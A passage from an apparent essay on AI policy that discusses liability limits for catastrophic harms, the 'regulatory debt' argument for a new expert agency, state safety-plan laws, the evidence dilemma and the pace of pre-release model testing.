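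The exception may be larger than he implies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing a model carries a 1% chance of $1 trillion in damage, and that a safeguard costing $3 billion would remove the risk. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the safeguard is worth buying. But a company worth $100 billion can lose at most $100 billion, so its expected loss is only $1 billion. That is less than the safeguard costs, so the company will not buy it just to avoid a lawsuit. Liability therefore works badly for disasters that would bankrupt whoever caused them, even though it works well for harms like an invented refund policy.

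Asad Ramzanali and Anna Lenhart (2026) see a different problem with old laws. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, they argue that a government builds up "regulatory debt" when it relies on laws written for other purposes and industries instead of passing ones suited to a new technology. They adapt the term from "technical debt", which programmers use for shortcuts that make later work harder. They count the June export controls as an example, and they also blame Congress for never dealing with data collection and market concentration in the older internet businesses on which AI companies depend. They want Congress to create an expert agency with power over safety testing, competition and data protection.

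The American rules on modified crops, which still rest on plant pest laws, support the view that old laws fit new technologies badly. But the *Howey* test shows that an old law can cover a new product without much trouble. The difference seems to be whether the old law was aimed at the same harm. *Howey* concerned people who trust a promoter with their money, and so did many token sales. Export controls fit hacking tools less well because they are meant to keep technology from foreigners, and an American criminal can misuse a hacking tool just as easily.

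A new agency would not guarantee speed, since the FAA was an expert agency with clear powers when it took nine years to regulate drones. An industry body might be faster. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed one modelled on FINRA, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Ramzanali and Lenhart reply that FINRA works only because it enforces federal law under the SEC's supervision, and AI has no comparable statute or supervisor.

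Some states have gone further than Congress. California and New York require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and an Illinois law will require them to hire independent auditors. These duties should go out of date slowly, because a developer has to update its own plan as its models improve.

### The evidence dilemma

In July 2026 a United Nations scientific panel on AI reported that policymakers were struggling to keep pace (Moon, 2026, *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up*). Researchers call the underlying difficulty the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act before they have good evidence of a risk may impose useless or harmful rules, but if they wait, the harm may come first. This is the Collingridge dilemma with less time to decide, because companies may replace a model before a study of it appears.

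Testing a model before release can provide early evidence. METR needs at least one or two weeks to evaluate a model, so a 30-day review leaves enough time if a government has the staff. Frazier and Rozenshtein doubt that the federal testing centre could keep up when companies release six models in three months, as they did recently.

The tests also go out of date. Before its November update, METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours because its tasks were too short. A regulator that had put those tasks into a binding rule would have had to amend the rule within months, while METR could write harder tasks.
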